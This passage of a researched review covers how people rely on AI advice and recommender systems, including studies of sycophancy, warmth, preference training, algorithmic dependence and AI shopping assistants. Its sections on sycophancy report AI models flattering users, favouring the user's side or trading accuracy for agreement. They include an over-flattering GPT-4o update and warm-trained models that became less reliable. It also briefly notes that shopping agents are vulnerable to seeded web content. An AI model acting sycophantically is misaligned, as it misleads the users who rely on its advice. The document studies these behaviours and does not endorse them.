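This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer agreement, but the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with open disapproval, on questions about whether the user had behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a good deal of agreement with even more, on decisions where few people have much pride at stake. People may want an adviser who is on their side but doesn't agree with everything. Flattery also seems to matter less than the arguments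 an adviser gives. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattering language did, and Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) in which agreement without flattery raised trust in AI.

### Warmth

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment tested warmth separately from agreement. A warm, informal style did not change how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, how much they trusted the adviser's ability or whether they would ask it again. The only detectable effect was that agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm.

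Warmth has little time to affect a user in a single reply. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied its effects over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, as it wrote. Adding the pattern made the model joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user as a friend would, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of the pattern, in the range −1 to +1, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday.

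These are the average differences between the friendly and the cold versions, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting to discuss problems with it, or using its advice or information | +2.7 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |

Kirk and colleagues found that friendliness made people slightly more inclined to rely on the assistant, but people did not find it more helpful. The study did not ask directly about trust in the advice, and helpfulness is its nearest measure. It also did not test whether the friendlier versions gave more accurate answers. When people discussed emotional matters instead of politics, they relied on the assistant 8.6 points more but rated it 4.3 points less helpful.

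The appeal of friendliness also faded. In the first session the friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth they were only 4 points more engaging. Sadness at parting from the assistant rose over the same weeks. About 23% of participants came to like their assistant less while growing sadder to leave it, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate one additional such case for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one.

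People liked moderately friendly versions best. Engagement and attachment peaked at a friendliness strength of about 0.5, and the friendliest version put people off. This fits Zehnle and colleagues' finding that people resist physical robots, but not Qin and colleagues' opposite result. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama at a strength of 0.28, so developers could make assistants friendlier and expect users to like them more.

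Training a model to be warm may make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers rewrote a model's answers to sound caring, with instructions to validate the user's feelings and keep every factual detail unchanged. Models trained to be warm became less reliable and more sycophantic. A single answer can therefore be made warmer without changing the facts, but a model that learns to be warm may also learn to avoid unwelcome facts.

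### How ratings can reward a pleasing manner

Developers commonly use people's preferences in training, and the steps show how manner can get ahead of accuracy:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

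In a standard version of the third step, the scores a and b of two answers have to satisfy

chance that raters prefer the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally accurate one that disagrees 60% of the time. Agreement is then worth ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points. If the question is so hard to check that raters choose a right answer over a wrong one only 55% of the time, being right is worth ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Assuming that the two effects add up, a wrong answer that agrees with the user outscores a right one that disagrees. If raters could check, and chose the right answer 90% of the time, being right would be worth 2.2 points and would easily win.

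These percentages are invented, but raters do have such leanings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer, and Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. The fourth step can then turn a slight leaning into a habit, because pleasing the rater benefits the assistant on every question. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and, according to The Decoder, admitted it had focused too much on short-term user feedback.

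Ratings probably don't fully explain sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of their training. On a test of personal advice, Tülu 3's average sycophancy score was 47.5% after it had learned only from a large body of text, 74.5% after it had also learned from examples of good answers, and 73.7% after preference training. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

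The preferred answers in the training data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, consistent with the usual account. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs, and the examples were about as sycophantic. Yang and colleagues note that larger models may differ. They add that developers used larger commercial models to write many of the examples, and those models had already gone through preference training. People's ratings may therefore have influenced the small models indirectly.

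### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

In 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The share of supporting arguments has not changed detectably since 2024. The estimated decline is 0.24 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance.

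A company's newer models are not always less sycophantic than its older ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Anthropic's own audit, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reproduces, scores Claude Opus 5 at 1.77 and the newer Opus 5.5 at 1.60, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

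Anthropic's low scores and Conlon and Schwardmann's results can both be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic counts excessive praise, agreement or apology that the user did not ask for, while Conlon and Schwardmann look at which side the arguments favour. An assistant could stop the excessive praise, agreement and apology and still give mostly the reasons the user hoped to hear, which would be much harder for her to notice.

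## How recommender systems make users depend on them

A recommender system influences people mainly through what it shows them first. It seldom argues for its choices, so it rarely persuades through its manner, as an AI assistant can. Writers often illustrate the size of this influence by saying that recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix and 35% of sales on Amazon. Both figures are old. Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025), in *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, take the first from a 2015 paper by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, two Netflix executives, and the second from a 2013 McKinsey report. Netflix's own researchers still use the 80% figure. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2015 paper for it and applies it to the 97 billion hours people watched in the first half of 2026.

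Neither figure tells us how much people would watch or buy if the recommendations disappeared.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Counting clicks would attribute her visit to the hat's page to the recommendation. But someone buying gloves probably wants other winter clothes too, and might have searched for a hat without it. The better a system predicts what people want, the more often it will recommend things they were about to look for.

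The three researchers used browsing records of 2.1 million people who visited 1.38 million Amazon products between September 2013 and May 2014. About 30% of page views came from clicks on recommendations. To find out how many of these clicks the recommendations had caused, the researchers looked for products whose visits suddenly jumped, as a book's might after its author appears on television. They kept only cases where the number of people going directly to the recommended products stayed roughly flat. Outside interest in those products hadn't changed, so the recommendations must have caused the extra clicks.

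Sharma, Hofman and Watts studied more than 4,000 jumps in visits to products on Amazon and found that recommendations caused about a quarter of the clicks on them. If that holds for all of Amazon's recommendations, they caused about 8% of page views, not 30%. An invented example with the same proportions shows the method. Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on a recommendation. A television appearance then brings 1,000 extra visitors, who add 30 clicks. The recommendations therefore cause 3% of visitors to click, which accounts for three of the usual 12 clicks. The other nine visitors would have found the recommended product anyway.

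In 2012, Belluf, Xavier and Giglio got a similar result from a month-long randomised experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site. They switched off recommendations for some users, and those who still had them viewed 5% to 9% more pages.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts regard a quarter as an upper limit, because people would search harder if the whole site stopped recommending things. But they studied only the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, which Amazon did not tailor to individual visitors. Personalised recommendations may cause a larger share of clicks. The records also cover visits, not purchases, so we can't use them to assess the figure of 35% of sales.

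Netflix has since estimated how much its personalised recommendations add to engagement, meaning how often people watch something. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles, then used the model to predict how engagement would change if Netflix chose its recommendations differently.

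| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Matrix factorisation represents each user and each item as a list of numbers. Even if 80% of viewing starts from a recommendation, people would still watch about 84% as much if recommendations were picked at random. The 16% drop is the effect of making recommendations random, not of removing them, because a random homepage still shows people things to watch. The row where people continue half-watched programmes also stayed in place in the model.

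Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people are much more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them than an average user is without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because the system picks people who were already inclined to watch the title. Another 42% arises because a recommendation has a larger effect on those people than on others. Only 7% comes from the effect that displaying the title would have on anybody, so most of what recommendations add comes from showing titles to the people they influence most.

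These estimates depend on the model, although its predictions of what people would watch instead agreed fairly well with a separate randomised experiment (a correlation of 0.86). The researchers were all Netflix employees or contractors. They measured engagement and chose not to say how much better off the recommendations make users.

People rely more on a recommender system as it improves. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix ran an experiment on 8.6 million subscribers in which a control group kept the old version while the others received routine updates. Aridor and colleagues report that the updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the share of sessions that began with a recommended title by 0.5%. People also found 1.3% more titles that they watched for at least half an hour. The share of titles they rated with a thumbs-up fell slightly, perhaps because they were trying things they would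 otherwise have skipped.

A subscriber who accepts more recommendations because they have improved relies on the system more, but she may be just as able to choose for herself. Sixty days of viewing records can't show whether that ability weakens.

### Why following the system can be rational

Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, offer a theory of how it might. Their model describes a user who makes a long series of choices, such as which film to watch. She can see some features of a film in advance, such as its genre and running time. She discovers others, such as a surprise ending, only by watching. Her enjoyment of a film is

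u = θ₁a₁ + … + θₛaₛ + θₛ₊₁aₛ₊₁ + … + θ_d a_d + ε

Each a is a feature of the film and each θ is how much she likes that feature. The first s features are visible in advance and the rest are hidden. The last term, ε, represents chance.

The user may not know her own tastes, the θs. She starts with a belief about them and revises it with experience, as the user in the Beta model does with her belief about an adviser's accuracy. When she chooses alone, she randomly draws one set of tastes that her current beliefs make plausible, picks the film whose visible features best suit those tastes, and learns from how much she enjoys it. Under this rule, known as Thompson sampling, she experiments a lot while she is unsure of her tastes and less as she learns them.

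The system can draw on ratings from many people who have already seen each film. Those ratings reflect the hidden features, since viewers who hated the ending will have given the film a lower rating. People's tastes also overlap, so the system can summarise films with a few underlying factors and needs to estimate only how much this user cares about each one. But she may start with far more information about her tastes than the system has.

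*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports a preregistered online experiment in which average ratings raised participants' earnings when everyone ranked the products alike. When tastes differed, they did not change average earnings but shifted money towards the type of consumer that the early ratings happened to favour. The system in Rafieian and Zuo's model avoids this problem by estimating each user's own tastes.

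Rafieian and Zuo compare a user who always chooses alone with one who always takes the recommendation. They judge both by regret, the value lost by choosing something other than the best available option. Over T choices,

regret(T) = expected sum, over all T choices, of (u of the best film − u of the film she watches)

Even if the user knew her tastes perfectly, she could pick only the film that looks best from its visible features. Let g be the average gap in enjoyment between that film and the one that is really best for her. Choosing alone costs her at least g every time, so

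regret when choosing alone ≥ g × T

The system makes mistakes at first because it doesn't know her, but the mistakes shrink as it learns. Rafieian and Zuo prove that

regret when following ≤ C × √T, where C = √(2σ²rH)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the chance term, r is the number of factors, and H measures the system's initial uncertainty about which film is best for her. If the system knows nothing about her, H is the natural logarithm of the number of films. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

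gain from following ≥ g × T − C × √T

If she makes four times as many choices, the first term quadruples, while the second only doubles. With any gap above zero, the gain eventually grows in proportion to the number of choices.

Suppose there are 150 films and the system starts with no information about her. With Rafieian and Zuo's values for film ratings (σ = 0.5 and r = 40), C is about 10. Suppose also that g is half a star, roughly its value in the model if visible and hidden features each contribute a standard deviation of half a star to her ratings.

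| Films watched | Least she loses by choosing alone | Most she loses by following | Guaranteed gain from following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 stars | 100 stars | None |
| 400 | 200 stars | 200 stars | None |
| 900 | 450 stars | 300 stars | 150 stars |
| 1,600 | 800 stars | 400 stars | 400 stars |

She would need more than two and a half years to reach 400 at three films a week, but perhaps a few days with short videos. These are worst cases for the system, and the real gain could come much sooner.

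Following the recommendations benefits the user in the long run because the system learns something from other people's experience that she cannot see herself. This is true even though she can inspect every film without effort and may know exactly what she likes. The dependence here involves neither the effort of searching nor weak self-control, which other researchers have used to explain dependence on algorithms.

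The argument requires the system to rank films by how much a user will enjoy them. Rafieian and Zuo assume this so that any harm they find cannot come from a conflict of interest, and they expect more harm where there is one. Netflix trains its system on signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, which it uses to predict whether people will keep subscribing. The goal of keeping subscribers overlaps with users' enjoyment but isn't the same. The evidence on whether Amazon favours its own products is mixed. Garcia Pires and colleagues cite a study by Waldfogel of more than 8 million search results, in which Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher on average than similar ones from other sellers. They also cite Jürgensmeier and Skiera, who looked at products' visibility across the whole site and found little sign of systematic favouritism.

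It is also doubtful that the gain grows steadily. In the model, the list of films never changes and the user can enjoy her favourite again and again, but real users run out of favourites. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) found that, on an educational technology platform, the benefits of personalisation came mostly in users' first weeks and then diminished, as people used up the material that suited them best.

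### What the user would lose if the system vanished

A user who watches only what the system picks may see a narrower range of films, and so learn less about her own tastes. Rafieian and Zuo give the example of a news reader with an interest in social justice. Once the algorithm correctly identifies this interest, it may show her little else, so she rarely finds out how she would feel about other topics.

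Ordinary regret doesn't capture this loss, because the recommendations she follows are good ones. Rafieian and Zuo therefore define counterfactual regret. At each choice, they ask what she would pick if the system were unavailable just this once and she had only what she had learned so far:

counterfactual regret(T) = expected sum, over all T choices, of (u of the best film − u of the film she would have picked herself)

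In another invented example, the best film on offer would give the user 5.0 stars' worth of enjoyment.

| Who chooses | Enjoyment | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| A user who has always chosen alone | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| A user who has always followed the system and now has to choose alone | 4.1 | 0.9 |

A user who follows the recommendations gains 0.4 stars per film. If the system vanishes, she loses 0.7 stars per film. Of this loss, 0.4 is a benefit she would never have had without the system. The other 0.3 comes from what she didn't learn while following the recommendations, and this part of the loss makes her dependent.

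She may still have been right to follow the recommendations. After 100 films she is 40 stars ahead of the user who chose alone. If she then lost the system, it would take another 133 films for her to fall behind, assuming she learned nothing from any of them. Following looks like a worse choice if the system stays but its recommendations deteriorate, for instance because the platform starts to sell the top places. Someone who doesn't know what else she would have liked would struggle to notice. Rafieian and Zuo warn of this danger, arguing that people who haven't learned their own preferences are easier to manipulate.

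### The test on film ratings

MovieLens is a public collection of film ratings that researchers often use to test recommender systems. Rafieian and Zuo used a version with about a million ratings by 6,040 people. They took 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films, and set aside 20 of each person's rated films. Each method of choosing picked one of those 20. Its regret was the person's rating of their favourite among the 20 minus their rating of the film it picked.

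The system was a matrix factorisation program that learned from 5,040 other users and from each new rating the person gave. It competed with a simulated user that judged films by their average rating and 50 common tags, such as "good soundtrack" and "great ending".

The system soon had lower regret than the simulated user, even when Rafieian and Zuo gave the simulated user, from the start, the tastes that best fitted all of the real person's ratings. People with moderately unusual tastes gained the most, because average ratings already served mainstream viewers well and the system could learn little from others about people with very unusual tastes. Similarly, Netflix's researchers found that recommendations helped titles of middling popularity the most.

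Rafieian and Zuo then simulated users who chose a sequence of films, either alone or by following the system. Those who followed the system watched better films but revised their beliefs about their own tastes less. When they had to choose without it, they made consistently worse choices, measured by regret, than users who had always chosen alone.

The test used real people's ratings but simulated how they learn their tastes. Real film-goers know about directors and actors and hear their friends' opinions, so 50 tags probably understate how well they can choose alone. They can also learn about their tastes from trailers or from what the system keeps offering them, while the simulated users learn only by watching. For both reasons, the test may exaggerate how dependent people become. Rafieian and Zuo suggest checking this with a long randomised field experiment.

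Some evidence comes from real learners, though it concerns categories and not tastes. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner studied people learning to sort imaginary aliens into groups. Participants clicked on grey boxes to reveal each alien's features, according to PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*. A control group saw a random assortment of aliens and could inspect every feature, while an algorithm personalised what others saw. As the study's title indicates, personalisation could leave people less accurate about the categories and too sure of themselves. If the same happens with films, a user may not realise how little she has learned about her own tastes. A laboratory task about aliens can't establish that, or show what years of recommended films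 would do.

### Switching the system off at random

If people lose the ability to choose because they never practise, occasional practice might preserve it. Rafieian and Zuo simulated a system that is unavailable at random, so that the user sometimes has to pick a film herself. With the system off 30% of the time, her counterfactual regret was about as low as if she had always chosen alone. Her actual regret stayed close to that of someone who always followed. (The pseudo-code in their appendix uses the same symbol for the chance that the system is *on*, but 30% off is what the main text describes, and it fits their conclusion that a little randomness is enough.)

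Part-time practice can work this well because learning has diminishing returns. A person learns a lot about whether she likes musicals from the first one she picks for herself, but very little from the tenth.

Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how likely she is to need it. In the invented example, choosing alone lowers her enjoyment of a film by 0.4 stars, so doing it for 30% of films lowers her average by 0.12 stars per film. The practice adds at most 0.3 stars to each film she later has to choose without the system. It is therefore worthwhile only if she expects to choose at least 40 films without the system for every 100 she watches while it is running. Fewer would be enough if she also values being able to spot bad recommendations.

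The simulated user always watches something, even when the system is off, but a real subscriber might open another app. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%, which suggests why a streaming service would be reluctant to turn its system off. A user can still go without recommendations some of the time on her own, by choosing every third film before she looks at them.

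### Accepting recommendations that are plainly worse

Rafieian and Zuo assume in their model that a dependent user follows every recommendation, and the recommendations are mostly good. Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, tested in five experiments whether real consumers follow bad ones. In the first, 157 people answered questions about their habits, such as how they used their phones, supposedly so that an algorithm could recommend a portable charger. They then chose from six chargers, two of which were identical to others on the list except that they cost more or held less charge. The recommendations were not based on people's answers.

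| What the algorithm recommended | Chose an inferior charger |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% |
| The better chargers | 8.3% |
| The inferior chargers | 49% |

People could have avoided this mistake without knowing anything about chargers, because the better version was on the same page. Those who chose an inferior charger were less confident in their decision than the others (65% versus 74%), so some of them may have sensed a problem and followed the recommendation anyway.

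Two of the later experiments tested whether limited attention or effort explained the result. In another, people gave in to inferior recommendations when they thought the algorithm knew more about the product than they did. The last tested consumer education as a remedy.

Banker and Khetani contrast their results with an older experiment by Fitzsimons and Lehmann, in which people chose the better product more often after experts had recommended an inferior one. People may have resisted that advice because it came from experts rather than from an algorithm that had just asked about their habits.

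Banker and Khetani call the behaviour "overdependence", but the charger experiment measured over-reliance in a single choice, by people who had never used the system before, so it doesn't show whether they would keep following its recommendations. Regular customers might learn to ignore recommendations from a shop that keeps suggesting overpriced chargers. But an overpriced charger works as well as a cheaper one, so a customer who didn't notice the price difference when she bought it may never discover it.

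### How a displayed rating changes what people say they like

Many recommender systems display a predicted rating next to each item. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments to test whether such predictions affect people's own opinions. In two of the experiments, people watched television programmes and said straight afterwards how much they had liked them. They also saw a recommender system's rating, which the researchers could raise or lower.

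People's own ratings moved towards the prediction they were shown. The effect was linear, so a prediction that was two stars too high shifted ratings about twice as far as one that was one star too high. The effect was weaker when the system seemed unreliable, which suggests that people took the prediction as evidence about what they liked and counts against the idea that any number would have had the same effect.

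Displayed ratings can also change what people will pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments on digital songs with 169 college students. In the first, students said how much they would pay for each song after seeing a rating of one to five stars. They believed that a system had based the ratings on their preferences, but the researchers had assigned them at random. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, each extra star raised the price people would pay by 10% to 15%. Students could listen to samples if they were unsure whether they liked a song, so they did not have to rely on the ratings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* presents the findings for a general audience.

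These experiments recorded what people said soon after they saw a rating. They don't show whether people enjoyed a programme more or only described it more favourably, or whether the effect lasts over months of using the same system. Experience might weaken the effect, since people paid less attention to predictions from a system they thought was unreliable.

But when a displayed prediction pulls a user's rating toward it, the system's errors become harder to see. Suppose a user would have given a film three stars, sees a prediction of four, and gives it 3.5. The system now appears to have been wrong by half a star instead of a whole one. It also adds her 3.5 to the data it uses for its next predictions. If her enjoyment shifted along with her rating, she may think she likes this kind of film more than she would have thought without the prediction. In Rafieian and Zuo's model, a user learns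 her tastes from how much she enjoys each film, and their test treats ratings as a good measure of that enjoyment. When the system displays its predictions, some of what she learns about her tastes may reflect those predictions.

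## How people use AI advice when they shop, and how sellers can influence it

A recommender system usually makes suggestions once a shopper has opened a shop's website or app. An AI assistant can help earlier, while the student in the laptop example is still working out what she needs. She asks a question, gets suggestions, perhaps checks them, and then buys something or doesn't. Researchers know far more about shoppers' questions to AI assistants than about the purchases that follow.

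Many shoppers never ask AI for advice. On one platform with its own assistant, only 6.1% of users had adopted it by July 2025, according to *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026). Adopters tended to be older than other users, were more often women, and spent more than twice as long logged in. Heavy users of the platform may have been more likely to adopt the assistant because they came across it more often.

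### Asking an assistant instead of a search engine

In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans to imagine running a city delivery business and to choose one SUV from each of five pairs (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every pair had a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model. The AI tool gave no sources and did not remember earlier questions.

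| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Complexity of queries (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct choices, four routine pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, one misleading pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

A query's complexity score counts one point for each car, each measurement and any calculation it mentions. People typed short queries into the search engine, often about one car at a time, but many asked the AI tool for the whole comparison at once. On the routine pairs, this cut the time in half with no detectable loss of accuracy.

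The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers picked because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, making the roomiest car look like the smallest. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked a single question about this pair. The 23 who got a wrong answer all chose the wrong car, and the seven who got a right answer all chose the right one. Most of the 23 had pasted in the researchers' question, while the seven tended to put it in their own words. Eleven people asked four or more questions, and all of them got correct answers and chose the right car.

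Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), notes that the figure was abnormally small for such a large car, so people had a clue that it was wrong. People using the AI tool also rated their results no less reliable than people using the search engine did.

We can't infer much about today's assistants from the 47% figure. The researchers deliberately chose a question that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and many current assistants search the web and link to their sources. Participants also earned nothing extra for choosing correctly, and someone spending her own money on a car might check the answer more carefully. The finding that people tend to stop searching once they get a quick, complete answer is more likely to hold up.

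A larger experiment found the same habit alongside better decisions. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes how 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to choose which of three smartphones or theme parks best met set criteria. ChatGPT users were faster and more often right. For theme parks, where the relevant facts were harder to find, 59% of them chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users. The institute's summary doesn't name the ChatGPT model or date the experiment, though it cites usage figures for 2024.

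Only 12% of the ChatGPT users visited any other website, compared with 73% of the Google users. Part of the gap exists because people using a search engine often have to open a page to get an answer. Still, 12% is far below the 86% of AI-using shoppers who say they verify AI recommendations elsewhere, according to a vendor's survey reported in WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity but consumer trust still lags*. Although ChatGPT had served them better, participants still preferred Google for future searches, which the institute attributes partly to habit and trust.

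### Flagging doubtful answers

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether a warning would make people check the AI's answers. They gave 120 people an AI tool and three pairs of cars, again with a misleading pair at the end. This time they used GPT-3 instead of the newer GPT-3.5, because it gave the probability of each word in its output. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red and all other numbers in green. A second group saw only the red coloring, and a third saw plain text.

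| Highlighting | Correct on the misleading pair |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red for doubtful numbers | 53% |
| Red for doubtful numbers, green for the others | 58% |

The colour highlighting worked by getting people to ask again. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting followed up on the misleading pair, compared with 2 of 19 without it. Highlighting raised follow-up questions much less on an earlier pair, where the first answer was right (5 of 24), so people were using the colours and had not just become warier in general.

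In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, a model's honest statements of doubt helped people judge its answers but did not help them answer the questions themselves. The car shoppers did better because they could act on their doubts. The researchers in the car study had given GPT-3 the true measurements for every query except the first one about the misleading pair. A second question would therefore normally bring the right answer, but a real assistant may repeat its mistake.

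More than four in ten people who saw the red numbers still chose the wrong car. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ detectably between people who saw warnings (3.8 and 4.0 out of 5) and people who saw plain text (4.1). The warnings had a clearer effect on how people used a doubtful answer than on what they thought of the tool.

### From the answer to the shop

How willing people are to follow an AI's recommendation depends partly on the product. *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions* (Mazzù, Andria and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people were more inclined to follow an AI than a human expert for products they could evaluate before buying. For products they could judge only by using them, the source made no difference unless the human expert was exceptionally reputable, in which case people preferred the human. The experiments measured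 intentions, which people do not always act on.

The best evidence on behaviour comes from *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), which used a panel of consumers in two English-speaking countries who let a company record their browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Iannelli and Ai looked at answers that recommended a specific product at one of 20 large retailers to people who had not visited that retailer in the past week. They compared each person's behaviour over the next 24 hours with that person's behaviour two, three and four weeks earlier.

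| What people did within a day | Usual rate per 100 | After 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the product's name | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Opened any product page at that retailer | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Opened the named product's page | 0.02 | 2.07 |
| Opened a product the assistant had not named | 1.4 | 2.6 to 3.5 |

About 2% of recommendations led to a visit to the named product's page within a day. But on 44% of the days when people opened a product page at that retailer, they viewed a product from the AI answer they had received. When Iannelli and Ai replaced that answer with a similar one given to someone else, the match fell to 1.5%, so the products were not just ones that everybody looks at.

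Iannelli and Ai can't rule out that the shoppers already had the product in mind before they asked, because the recommendations were not assigned at random. However, they found that few people had named the product earlier in the conversation, and that visits to it did not rise when the same people were equally active online but had not received an answer recommending it.

People who went to the shop after reading the answer kept looking around. They viewed two or more products in 31% of these visits, compared with 26% of their other visits, and ran about as many web searches as usual on the day of the answer. They were less passive than the shoppers in the laboratory, who mostly stopped at the first answer. But the two groups are not directly comparable, because people in the panel were shopping for themselves and the browsing figures leave out everyone who read the answer and never went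 to the shop.

The same pair of researchers found a similar pattern for brands in *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026). They followed people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini recommended it. Over the next week, 7.2% searched for the brand, up from a usual 2.9%, and 1.8% opened a page for it at a retailer, up from 0.8%. A passing mention had less than half the effect. Rival brands that the answer left out hardly gained.

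Retailers see little of this in their own traffic data. After a recommendation, 89% of visits to the shop showed no sign of the assistant's link, and more than half followed a web search. Someone who reads about a laptop in ChatGPT and then types its name into Google looks to the shop like any other Google visitor. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which reports on how AI conversations lead to shopping and so benefits if brands believe assistants matter. They also don't disclose the size of their panel.

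### Rejecting, buying and delegating

In a November 2026 news item, *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, Broderick (2026) reported that consumers reject about six in ten products suggested by AI shopping assistants. The figure is hard to use because the item's summary attributes it to "new research" without naming the study or explaining what counted as a rejection. It also doesn't necessarily mean that shoppers are dissatisfied. A student who asks for five laptop suggestions and buys one has rejected 80% of them but may be delighted with the advice.

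Conversation records rarely show whether people follow an AI's shopping advice, because people seldom tell the assistant what they decided. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which people wanted help with a purchase, most often a hotel. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them, but the user wrote again about the same purchase in only 18. One user rejected the suggested hotels as too expensive and too far away, and nobody reported buying anything or giving up. An AI labelled the conversations and no person independently checked its labels, but too many outcomes are missing for labelling errors to be the explanation.

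Sales through an assistant's links reflect only part of its influence on what people buy. Iannelli and Ai cite a study by Kaiser and Schulze, which measured the visits and transactions that ChatGPT's links brought to online shops and found that the channel was still small. If most people reach the shops by another route, as they did in the panel, these counts miss most of the assistant's influence.

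The evidence on whether people would let an assistant buy for them consists mainly of what they say they would do. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January 2026, 31% were willing to let AI narrow their choices of household supplies and 28% of personal electronics. Respondents were less receptive to tools that would decide for them, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that people accept AI less readily when it acts than when it advises. How carefully people check an assistant's purchases is harder to observe, because a shopper who delegates may never open the shop's website and so may not leave the browsing records that researchers now use to study checking.

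### Getting a product into the answer

If an AI answer influences which laptop a student looks up, the laptop's maker has a strong reason to want to appear in it. One way to do so is to write web pages that assistants are likely to find and repeat, known as generative engine optimisation. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, cites research suggesting that shopping agents are vulnerable to it. Tannenbaum's employer, Aiso, sells services to improve brands' visibility in AI answers. An answer influenced this way carries no ad label, because the seller hasn't paid the assistant's operator.

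A seller can also pay the AI's operator for advertising. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The ChatGPT advertisements reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI and Perplexity, another AI company, for a design that adds the advertisement as an extra component without changing the answer.

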